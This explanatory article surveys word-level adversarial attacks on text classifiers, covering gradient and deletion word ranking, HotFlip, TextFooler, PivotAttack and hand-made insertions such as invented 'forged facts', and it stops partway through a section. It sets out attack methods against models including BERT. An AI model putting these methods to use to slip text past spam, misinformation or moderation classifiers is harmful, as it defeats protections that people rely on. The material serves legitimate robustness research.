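# Word-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers: gradient ranking, grammar constraints and Word Mover's Distance

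## What a word-level attack is and why text is harder to attack than images

A word-level adversarial attack changes a few words of a text so that a text classifier puts it in the wrong category, while a human reader would still put it in the right one. Text classifiers are programs that sort texts into categories, such as spam filters and programs that label film reviews positive or negative. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) reproduces a typical case from 2018. A viewer had complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and a classifier labelled the review negative with 78 percent confidence. The attackers replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8 percent confidence, though a person would still read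 it as negative.

The altered review is an adversarial text, and the program under attack is the target classifier. Such attacks are older than the neural networks that now do most text classification. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) traces them to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 and 2005. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that spammers are limited in what they can change, because a doctored message still has to deliver its advertisement.

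### How a classifier processes a review

Any reader would label the one-line review "this was a good movie" positive. Before a neural network can classify it, each word must become a list of numbers. The crudest method is one-hot encoding. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word becomes a list of 10,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at that word's position. Most neural classifiers instead use a word vector (or embedding) for each word, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The vectors of words used in similar contexts lie close together.

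Words that appear in similar contexts do not always have similar meanings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, listed the nearest neighbours of "good" in the word vectors of an ordinarily trained film-review classifier. The closest was "great", then "decent", and then "bad". "Good" and "bad" are adjectives that go with the same nouns, which is enough to bring their vectors close together. Any attack that looks for substitutes among neighbouring vectors may therefore choose a word with the opposite meaning.

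The network computes a probability for each label from the word vectors. The loss measures its error on a review and is usually J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the input and y the correct label. If the correct label for "this was a good movie" is "positive" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The loss gradient, ∇ₓJ, contains one number for each number in the input, measuring how fast the loss rises when that input number increases slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the whole gradient in one pass. Engineers use gradients during training to adjust the network's parameters and lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it.

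White-box attackers have access to the inside of the classifier, including its parameters and gradients. Black-box attackers can only submit texts and look at the outputs, which may include probabilities or only a label, so they have to learn by trial and error what white-box attackers can calculate.

### The fast gradient sign method on images

Much of the early work on text borrowed from a recipe for images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

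x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known demonstration, this made the classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look identical to a person.

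According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n input numbers by a weight and summing the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 7, which could easily change the classifier's decision. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but they behave linearly enough for the method to work. On handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a stronger network to 89.4 percent, although people can still read the altered digits.

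### Why the same step fails on text

Text is harder to attack than images because it lacks two properties that images have. Samanta and Mehta (2017) observe in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* that any pixel value from 0 to 255 is valid. People also don't notice a slight change to a pixel.

Liang and colleagues tried the method on text anyway. They attacked a character-level classifier, which takes in letters rather than words, using a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle that it had correctly classified as Means of Transportation. The attack changed the classification to Company, but it also turned "is a dual purpose motorcycle" into "isaaadualepurposecmotorcycle", with a letter in place of every space.

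The encoding probably explains why the attack changed the spaces but not the letters. In the type of classifier Liang and colleagues attacked, which *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) describes, a letter is a one-hot list but a space is a list of zeros. A small step leaves a letter's 1 as the largest entry, whereas even a tiny increase in a list of zeros makes some letter the largest entry. Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the few characters with the largest gradients, and got "purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea".

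A classifier that takes in whole words has the same problem in another form. Its word vectors are continuous, so the gradient exists and an attacker can take the step, but the step doesn't land on a word. Miyato and colleagues measured a cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) of 0.361 between "good" and "bad". If we scale both vectors to length one, that is a straight-line distance of about 0.85. The vectors have 256 coordinates, so a step of ε = 0.007 in each covers about 0.11, roughly an eighth of the way to "bad" if it happens to point there. The nearest word is still "good". The attacker can raise ε, but words are isolated points in the 256-dimensional space, so a longer step will mostly end between them too, and the nearest word may have nothing to do with the original.

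Miyato and colleagues perturbed word vectors only during training, to make the classifier behave more smoothly, and did not try to produce adversarial texts. They said the method was no longer meant as a defence against an attacker, since a perturbed vector matches no word. It reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39 to 6.21 percent.

Changes to text are also harder to measure than changes to images. One can measure the difference between two images by subtracting their pixels, but there is no clear equivalent for sentences, as the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes. Counting edited words is easy but a poor measure. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of inserting "not", a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. The same paper's gradient-based attack cut one model's accuracy from 94.2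 to 2.5 percent, which is evidence that the discreteness of text is an obstacle to attacks but doesn't guarantee safety.

### The first attempt, in 2016

In the earliest relevant paper, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) found a simple way around the empty space. They attacked a film-review classifier built on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes a review one word at a time and feeds its own state back into itself at each step. This loop complicates computing gradients, so they unrolled it into a chain with one link per word, which can be differentiated using the ordinary rules.

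Each word vector in this classifier had 128 coordinates. For a word they wanted to change, the attackers computed whether each coordinate had to increase or decrease to lower the score of the current label. They then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose coordinates differed from the original's in the way that best matched these increases and decreases, and replaced the original with it. They repeated this on other words until the label flipped. Every intermediate text therefore consisted of real words.

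The attack worked on all 2,000 reviews in the training set. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, or about one word in eight, since the reviews averaged 71.06 words. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only reviews the classifier had trained on, and the classifier was weak, with 100 percent accuracy on its training reviews but only 78.21 percent on new ones. The attack also produced bad sentences. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Such substitutions are predictable because the matching rule compares directions without limiting distance, so it can replace "I" with "excellent", which lies in the right direction, however far away it is. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

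### What counts as success

A reader would still label the "Excellent wouldn't rent" review negative, but would notice at once that something was wrong with it. The example therefore meets only some of the requirements Liang and colleagues set out. The classifier must err, and the change must not draw a reader's attention. The text must also remain useful, meaning that people still understand it and classify it correctly without much effort.

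Each requirement is easy to meet if one ignores the others. Swapping "good" for "bad" in "this was a good movie" will almost certainly flip the classifier's label, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the label should change because the review is now negative. Counting such cases as successes inflates the attack's success rate. They therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (higher means closer), and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial texts with one or two changed words, or 2 percent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

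The requirement that nobody notice the change also means something different for text than for images. People can't see a change of 0.007 in a pixel, but they can see every changed word, so an attacker can at best make the change look like something the author would have written. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a review calls *Spider-Man* better than any blockbuster "we had to endure last summer". They inserted "boring" before "summer", and the classifier went from 97.8 percent positive to 90.2 percent negative, although "boring" describes last summer and the review still praises the film. The insertion changes the meaning a little, since the reviewer never called the summer boring, but it preserves the verdict on the film, which is a weaker condition than preserving the meaning.

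### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for building such attacks, splits each one into a goal, a set of possible changes, a set of constraints and a search method. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) use the same scheme in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* and argue that many attacks that look distinct differ in only one part. For the papers of 2017 to 2019, it helps to treat word ranking as a separate part, although *TextAttack* includes it in the search method.

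To attack the sentence "this was a good movie", the attacker first ranks its words by influence score, which measures how much each word supports the current label. "Good" will score high and "was" close to zero. The attacker then builds a candidate pool of substitutes for "good", perhaps "nice", "decent", "goods" and "bad", and uses constraints to remove some of them. A part-of-speech constraint requires the substitute to be in the same word class, so it removes the noun "goods" but keeps "bad". A limit on the distance between word vectors may also keep "bad".

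The search decides which of the remaining changes to try and in what order. Trying every combination is practical only for very short texts. If a text has N words and each has M substitutes, there are (M+1)^N − 1 altered versions, a count given in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021). With five substitutes per word, our five-word review has 7,775 altered versions, and a 71-word review has about 10^55. Most attacks therefore search greedily. They replace the highest-ranked word with the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, keep that change, and go on to the next word until the label changes. For ten words with five candidates each, this takes at most fifty trials plus the ranking, but it can miss changes that work only in combination.

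### Two routes

After 2016, researchers split over how to use the gradient. In one approach, the attacker uses only words in the vocabulary. The attacker edits influential words under set rules, using the gradient to choose which words to change and what to put in. Liang and colleagues did this partly by hand in 2017, and Samanta and Mehta automated the procedure in July of that year. In December, Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced a way to estimate, from a single gradient computation, which swap would raise the loss most.

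The other approach, as with images, is to perturb the word vectors freely and then replace each one with the real word whose vector is closest (nearest-neighbour search). Gong and colleagues proposed this in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* on 22 January 2018. They measured the quality of the altered texts with Word Mover's Distance, which is how far the words of one text must move in vector space to become those of another. They withdrew the paper two days later because it lacked "some crucial details", and said that they would resubmit a full version. In December 2018, Lei, Wu and colleagues returned to editing the text directly in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, but paraphrased whole sentences as well as single words. They proved that for some simplified classifiers, a greedy search comes within a fixed factor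 of the best possible attack.

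## Ranking words by their influence on the classifier

There are two basic ways to compute a word's influence score. The attacker can delete the word and record how far the classifier's confidence falls, which works on any classifier that reports a confidence. An attacker with white-box access can instead compute the score from the loss gradient.

### Both scores on a three-word review

A very simple classifier might score a review by counting words. Each "good" adds 2.0 points, each "extremely" 0.5 and each "film" 0.1, and the classifier then subtracts 1 from the total. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the resulting score z into a probability that the review is positive. "Extremely good film" scores 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.832.

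To score "good" by deletion, the attacker submits "extremely film". The total drops to −0.4 and the confidence to 0.401, so "good" scores 0.431. Deleting "extremely" instead lowers the confidence to 0.750, so "extremely" scores 0.082.

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. In this classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to a word's count is −(1 − p) times the word's weight. Since 1 − p is 0.168, the derivative is −0.336 for "good" and −0.084 for "extremely". A negative derivative means that more of the word would lower the loss, so the word supports the correct label.

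| Word | Weight | Confidence without it | Fall in confidence | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | 0.401 | 0.431 | −0.336 |
| extremely | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.082 | −0.084 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.014 | −0.017 |

The two methods give the same order, as they always will for this kind of classifier when each word occurs once, because both scores then depend only on the word's weight. But deletion measures the full effect of removing a word, while the gradient measures only the slope at the original text. Deleting "good" raises the loss by 0.729, more than the 0.336 predicted from the slope, because the loss climbs faster as the classifier's confidence falls. For "extremely", which has a smaller effect, the prediction is closer, at 0.084 against a true rise of 0.103.

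### What each method costs

Scoring the words in an n-word text by deletion takes n + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each version with a word removed. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however long the text is.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared ranking methods by running otherwise identical attacks. One target was BERT, a 2018 Google language model that researchers train further for tasks such as sorting reviews. With one set of substitutes, a successful attack on a Yelp review took an average of 189 queries with deletion ranking and 55 with gradient ranking. The gap of 134 is about the number of words in a typical Yelp review.

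A method that uses fewer queries isn't always faster. Liang and colleagues needed 116 hours on a desktop computer to collect influential phrases from a large training set with gradients, and 107 hours to do it by blanking out words. The number of queries still matters to an outsider, because a service may block someone who sends too many.

### Turning a gradient vector into one score

The word-count classifier has one input number per word, so each word has one derivative. A neural classifier that uses 300-dimensional word vectors has 300 derivatives per word, so the attacker has to reduce them to one score per word before ranking the words.

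The most common choice is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another is its largest entry, ignoring signs. A third is the dot product of the gradient and the word vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The table shows all three for two words with invented two-dimensional vectors, in a review the classifier labelled positive.

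| Word | Word vector | Loss gradient | Length | Largest entry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| slow | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.36 |

"Good" ranks first by length, and "slow" ranks first by largest entry. Only the product shows that "good" supports the positive label and "slow" counts against it.

Ranking words by gradient size alone can mislead an attacker, because the size shows how sensitive the classifier is to a word but not whether the word already lowers its confidence. Suppose the word-count classifier also includes "slow", with a weight of −0.8. "Extremely good slow film" then has a confidence of 0.690, and the gradient sizes are 0.620 for "good", 0.248 for "slow" and 0.155 for "extremely". An attacker who deletes words in that order will delete "slow" second, but removing "slow" from the original review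 raises the classifier's confidence to 0.832. The ranking is less harmful if the attacker replaces words, since swapping "slow" for something harsher would still push the label towards negative.

*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) notes that the squared length of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as the length, does not directly measure the amount of evidence for a category. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that high sensitivity may be pure noise.

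Taking the largest entry loses more information than taking the length, because it discards every coordinate but one. The coordinates of a word vector usually have no meaning of their own, so there is little reason to single one out. The same objection applies to summing the entries, which *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists as an option alongside the length and the product. The sum has a sign, but the sign is weak evidence of whether the word supports the label.

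The product is easier to interpret because, as *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out, it equals the gradient for the single 1 in the word's one-hot list. The derivatives in the word-count example are of this kind, so they needed no reduction.

The product has two weaknesses of its own, which *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) discusses. First, it ignores any part of the gradient perpendicular to the word vector. In the table, the gradient for "good" has an entry of 0.4 in a direction where the word vector has 0, so that entry adds nothing to the score. Second, the product depends on where the origin of the vector space lies. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount and adjusting the classifier to match changes the products but leaves every prediction the same. The paper moves the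 origin from its arbitrary default position to the average of all the word vectors.

The choice of scoring method can greatly change a word's rank. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) scored the words of one film review for a BERT classifier. "Eastwood" ranked highest by gradient length and lowest by the product.

One study tested which influence scores to trust by planting artificial words in the training data that determined the label. The
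trained classifier had learned to rely on these words: it labelled texts containing them almost perfectly, while a classifier without this training did no better than chance. A good influence score should therefore rank the planted words highest. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple cases, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT. An attacker can't assume that a score with a better theoretical justification will rank words better.

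### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

An influence score tells the attacker which word to replace, but not what to replace it with. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient to answer both questions at once in HotFlip. They estimated the change in loss from a swap as

change in loss ≈ (new vector − old vector) · ∇J

where ∇J is the loss gradient at the old word and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as before. For "good" in the table, at (1, 0), a substitute at (0.5, 0) has an estimated effect of (−0.5, 0) · (−0.3, 0.4) = 0.15. A substitute at (1, 1) has an estimated effect of 0.4. The better swap lies in the direction that the product ignored, so a word's score by the product is a poor guide to how much damage a replacement can do.

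The estimate takes little computation because the gradient is the same for every candidate. A 71-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow about 710,000 single swaps. Testing them all would take one query per swap, whereas HotFlip needs one forward pass, one backward pass and simple arithmetic. To make several changes, the attacker recomputes the gradient after each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the b most promising partly altered texts at every step instead of only the best. Making r changes this way takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes.

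The formula assumes that the slope is constant between the old word and the new one. In the word-count classifier, replacing "good" with a word of weight 0.8 has an estimated effect of 0.202 on the loss and a true effect of 0.329. That error is harmless, but in a neural network the slope can change direction between two distant words. Limiting the distance keeps the new word similar in meaning and should also make the estimate more reliable.

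Ebrahimi and colleagues also banned swaps between forms of the same word, and only the 41 adversarial texts mentioned earlier met all their rules. One of these replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative review that called *Enigma* "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The classifier then labelled the review positive, although it still praises only the title. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to be much of a threat.

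The same estimate worked far better on characters. By changing up to a tenth of the characters in each text, HotFlip fooled a character-level news classifier on more than 90 percent of texts, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90 percent confident in the wrong label. The strict rules therefore probably explain the shortage of word-level examples more than the estimate does.

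### When the rankings disagree

Neural networks don't simply add up points, so deletion and gradients can rank their words differently. Saturation is the simplest case. For example, the word-count classifier could add 3 points for each "good" but cap the total from "good" at 2. "Extremely good film" would still have 1.6 points, and deleting "good" would still lower the confidence from 0.832 to 0.401. But the gradient for "good" would be zero, because a slightly higher or lower count would leave its contribution at the cap. "Extremely" would keep its gradient of −0.084. An attacker who ranks words by gradient would therefore start with "extremely" and leave "good" until last, after "film".

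Integrated gradients, which Bastings and colleagues also tested, addresses this problem by averaging the gradient over many points between a baseline, such as an empty text, and the real text. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. For "good", the gradient is 3 until the count reaches two thirds and 0 from there to 1, so the average is 2, which is exactly what "good" contributes. But Bastings and colleagues used 100 or 1,000 points per text, which takes far more passes than deletion does on a 20-word review.

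Deletion fails when either of two words is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose "good" and "great" each add 2 points, but their combined contribution is capped at 2. In "good great film", deleting either word changes nothing, since the other still reaches the cap. Both words get a deletion score of zero, and their gradients are also zero, so both rankings put "film" first. Yet deleting "good" and "great" together would lower the confidence from 0.750 to 0.289. Reviewers often repeat themselves, so this problem is probably common.

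### Liang and colleagues' blanking test

In 2017, Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on real classifiers. For the black-box version, they replaced one word at a time with spaces. They used one space per letter because the character-level classifier was sensitive to layout.

One text was a 70-word description of the television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, which the classifier had labelled Film with 95.5 percent confidence. The experiment used 70 versions of it, each with a different word blanked out. Blanking out "television" lowered the confidence by 42.2 percentage points and "British" by 26.9, the two largest falls. Blanking out the first "Edward" raised the confidence to 98.2 percent, so this method also shows when a word counts against the label.

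A word's score also depends on how the word is removed. When Liang and colleagues cut "British" from the text, the classifier's confidence fell by 35.0 points instead of 26.9. Other attacks replace the word with a marker for an unknown word. None of these methods is the obvious choice, and all of them may produce texts unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

For the white-box version, Liang and colleagues looked for the largest gradients regardless of sign. In the character-level classifier, they marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each text. A word with at least three marked characters counted as "hot", and neighbouring hot words formed a hot phrase. They listed the most frequent hot phrases for each category. The list for buildings started with "historic", "building" and "church".

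Liang and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the hot phrases were the same whether they used gradients or blanking. Each method also missed useful words that the other found. Blanking missed "disappointed" and "terrible" in product reviews, and gradients missed "beautiful" and "charming" in film reviews. They concluded that the methods were effective and complementary.

The overlap is encouraging for black-box attackers, but it comes from lists of phrases that were frequent across whole training sets. Two methods could agree on those phrases and still rank the words of a particular review differently. For individual texts, Liang and colleagues reported only that the hot phrases were "often the same". Dropping the sign also makes the lists harder to interpret. "Not" came seventh among the gradient-based phrases for positive product reviews, but its rank doesn't show whether it supported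 the positive label, as in "not bad", or counted against it.

### TextFooler and the case for ranking

TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) and often used as a baseline in later papers, scores each word by deleting it. If the label stays the same, the score is the fall in the classifier's confidence in that label. If the label changes, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. Samanta and Mehta had also used a score with two cases in 2017. In the three-word review, deleting "good" turns the label negative. Confidence in "positive" falls by 0.431 and confidence in "negative" rises by the same amount, so "good" scores 0.862. "Extremely" stays at 0.082. The second case moves words whose deletion alone changes the label further up the ranking.

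TextFooler then removes very common words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. It goes through the remaining words in order and tries substitutes for each. Ranking uses only a small share of the queries. On film reviews averaging 20 words, an attack on BERT took 166 queries, about 20 of them for ranking.

To test whether the ranking was worth having, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words, while keeping the share of altered words the same. The results for BERT were dramatic:

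| Texts | Words changed | Accuracy before attack | After attack, ranked words | After attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News articles | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The sentence pairs come from SNLI, a dataset that asks the classifier to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Changing randomly chosen words did much less damage than changing highly ranked ones in all three cases, and Jin and colleagues concluded that the ranking was crucial.

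### How much the order matters without a fixed budget

Yoo and colleagues got a much less striking result a year later. They also tried a random order, but let the attack continue until it succeeded or had tried every word. They tested several sources of substitutes. The strictest used neighbouring words whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A looser one used HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic components and offers more substitutes. The table gives success rates against BERT.

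| Ranking | Yelp, neighbouring vectors | Yelp, HowNet | Film reviews, HowNet | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 33.7% | 91.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% |
| Gradient length | 33.2% | 77.6% | 56.6% | 68.4% |
| Blanking × best substitute | 35.3% | 95.1% | 73.6% | 86.9% |
| Random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 48.8% | 82.6% |

Deletion beats random order by less than 4 points with the strict substitutes, but by almost 20 points on Yelp reviews with HowNet. Ranking by gradient length does worse than random order on the sentence pairs. Deletion and blanking do at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and substitutes. Attackers without access to the gradient are therefore at little disadvantage when ranking words, at least compared with those who use its length.

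PWWS, in the third row, multiplies a word's blanking score by the largest effect that any available substitute has on the classifier. An influential word can be useless to the attacker if all its permitted substitutes affect the classifier the same way the original does. On film reviews, PWWS's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than deletion's. But PWWS has to try the substitutes before it can rank the words, so it used an average of 205 queries on the same reviews, against 59 for deletion. In 8 of the 15 combinations, it used more queries than a greedy search that tries every swap at every step.

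Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, explain why the order matters so little under strict rules. They counted the permitted neighbours in the word vectors that Yoo and colleagues had used, and found an average of 0.72 per word at a cosine similarity of 0.9. With so little to choose from, most rankings lead to the same few swaps.

Without the rules, nearly every attack on film reviews succeeded, whatever order the words were tried in. Ranking words by deletion still reduced the share of words changed from 20.2 percent with a random order to 16.4 percent, and the number of queries from 173 to 148. Under the strict rules, ranking by deletion took more queries than a random order, 30 against 13, for nearly the same success rate.

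This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Jin and colleagues fixed the number of edits, so every edit to an unimportant word was wasted. Yoo and colleagues set no such limit, so a random order would usually reach the important words eventually. Ranking therefore mainly helps attackers who want to change few words. That includes anyone who wants the changes to go unnoticed, so ranking is a substantial benefit even where it barely changes the success rate.

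Ranking also commits the attacker to an order before the first edit, even though each edit can change the influence of the remaining words. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mutates and combines them. Under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0 percent of film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1 percent, but the genetic algorithm needed 3,226 queries per text, while TextFooler's search needed 77.

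*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) ranks words but explores several partly altered texts at once, because following a single one can lead to unnecessary edits. One of its rankings comes from LIME, which hides random subsets of the words, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The weights of that model serve as influence scores.

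### Gradient ranking since 2025

Researchers still use gradients when they have access to them. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adapts TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier that labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative. It replaces TextFooler's deletion step with gradients because this takes two passes per tweet instead of one query per word.

BERT splits rare words into fragments called tokens, so a word may have several gradients. Subedi and colleagues average them to get a raw score for the word, then subtract the mean score of all the words in the tweet and divide by the standard deviation. The attack considers only words that score above a threshold, so it can leave most of a tweet unchanged if one or two words stand out. A token's gradient is a vector, but their formula treats it as a single number and doesn't specify how to convert it. As "Eastwood" showed,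 that choice can reverse a ranking.

The attack produced adversarial texts for 5,046 tweets, or 64.86 percent of those the classifier had labelled negative, and replaced about two words in each. The classifier's accuracy on the whole dataset fell from 80.33 to 70.29 percent, a modest drop partly because the attack did not change any other tweets. The success rate is somewhat generous because it includes tweets that the classifier still labelled negative, as long as its confidence in that label had fallen below 0.5. Subedi and colleagues did not run the same attack with words ranked by deletion or in random order, so their result shows that gradient ranking works on BERT but not that it works better than those alternatives.

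*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It tries to detect adversarial texts by finding the words that an attacker has changed. Among the rankings it compares, a gradient-based one consistently placed the changed words highest. Rankings based on attention, the weights that a network like BERT uses to combine information from different words, did notably worse on word-level attacks. The results suggest that successful substitutes tend to be words to which the classifier is unusually sensitive. They don't prove that gradients are the best way to choose which words to replace, because the test used texts that attackers had already altered.

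*One Word is Enough* (2026) also uses the squared length of the gradient, in an attack on programs that rank documents for a search query. One version of the attack uses it to find the most sensitive position in a document and makes a single-word change there. The sign matters less here because the attacker wants to know where a new word would have the most effect, not whether the existing word helps or hurts.

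### Ranking without confidences

Ranking words by deletion requires a classifier that reports its confidence, but many services return only a label. In the three-word review, an attacker who sees only labels learns that deleting "good" changes the label and that deleting "extremely" or "film" doesn't. In a longer review, probably no single deletion will change the label, so every word would score zero.

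If the classifier is a large language model, the attacker can prompt it to report its confidence. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses this reported confidence in place of a probability and otherwise ranks words by deletion as usual.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, who are not the group behind the 2017 paper, select words by a different principle that needs only labels. Instead of removing one word and keeping the rest, they keep a small set of words and disturb the others at random. If the label almost always survives, the set is enough to hold it in place, and they call it a pivot set. More precisely, they estimate the probability

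p(S) = P(label unchanged | the words in S stay the same)

and look for the smallest set S for which it exceeds a threshold. They start with an empty set and add one word at a time, each time choosing the word that raises the estimate most. For the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the first choice is "great". That isn't enough to pass the threshold, so they add "character", and the pair becomes the pivot set. The attack then replaces these words with close neighbours.

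Each estimate requires repeated queries, and the number of queries is limited. Liang, Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the choice between candidate sets as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each candidate set is a machine and each query is a play. Their algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on every estimate and makes further queries where the bounds don't yet show which set is best, instead of testing all sets equally often.

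One paper argues that scoring words separately misses groups of words that matter together. In "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", its method picks out "hard" and "resist", which express the praise only in combination. Another attack, which uses LIME, picks out "even" and "it" from the same review.

Attacking a pivot set can also fail, because the text may contain another set of words that is enough to preserve the label. In "good great film", keeping "good" preserves the label, so "good" alone can form a pivot set, but replacing it does not change the label while "great" remains. If PivotAttack has queries left, it then moves on to the other words, ranked by the estimates it has already made.

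With a limit of 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded on 16.8 percent of Yelp reviews against an LSTM classifier, compared with 11.9 percent for the LIME-based attack. On short film reviews, the rates were 50.6 and 48.3 percent. When Liang, Xiao and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, PivotAttack's success rate fell to 13.7 percent on Yelp and 46 percent on film reviews. Choosing the right words helped, but random words still achieved more than four fifths of the original success rate on both datasets.

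## Insertions, deletions and replacements made partly by hand

An attacker can use influence scores to find where a text is vulnerable, but someone still has to write the altered version. In 2017, Liang and colleagues used gradients to choose which words to target and had a person do most of the writing.

They first experimented on images. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value, but they changed only the 4,000 values with the largest gradients, 2.66 percent of the total, and the classifier still made a mistake. Changing the 40,000 values with the smallest gradients left the label the same. The fast gradient sign method had turned text into gibberish, but they kept the idea of concentrating on the few inputs that matter most, and looked for edits that a human writer might make there.

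### Hot phrases

The classifier sorted short encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 categories, such as Company, Building and Film. To change a description's predicted category from Company to Building, an attacker must know which words the classifier associates with buildings and where to insert them.

The words come from lists of frequent high-gradient phrases, which Liang and colleagues called hot training phrases and had collected for each category from 560,000 training texts. For example, "historic" is a hot phrase for the Building category and appears in 7,279 texts. The attacker collects the phrases only once, but needs both the classifier and its training data, which is more than most white-box attacks require.

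To decide where to change a description, the attacker computes its gradient. The phrases with high gradients, called hot sample phrases, matter most to the current label. The attacker then inserts new material near them, misspells them or removes part of them.

### Inserting a word or a fact

One description began by calling the Uganda Securities Exchange the "principal stock exchange of Uganda", and the classifier labelled it Company with 99.7 percent confidence. When Liang and colleagues inserted "historic" before "principal", the classifier labelled the description Building with 88.6 percent confidence.

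The effect of the insertion depended on its position. When "historic" appeared further down, before "exchange had just one listing", the classifier still chose Company with 99.6 percent confidence. Unlike the first position, this one was not next to a hot sample phrase. This type of network detects patterns in short stretches of neighbouring characters, so an insertion probably has most effect when it disturbs a stretch that the label depends on.

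Inserting one word often isn't enough to change the label, and scattering several through a text makes it hard to read, so Liang and colleagues put them in a single clause. One text described a record by the South Korean band Big Bang, released by YG Entertainment, and the classifier labelled it Album with 99.9 percent confidence. They searched the web for the company's name together with hot phrases for Company, then inserted "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea" after the name. The clause contains three hot phrases, "entertainment", "company" and "founded", and the label changed to Company with 94.0 percent confidence.

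If they couldn't find a suitable fact, they made one up. They called this a forged fact and rejected any that an internet search could disprove. For example, they added to a description of the Lionceau, a French light aircraft, that it "has appeared in an American action movie directed by Ron Howard". The classifier changed its label from Means of Transportation to Film, with 82.4 percent confidence. The insertion preserves the category, since a reader will still say the text is about an aircraft, but it adds a false statement. A spammer may not mind that, but the edit is unsuitable when the altered text must remain accurate.

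### Misspelling a word

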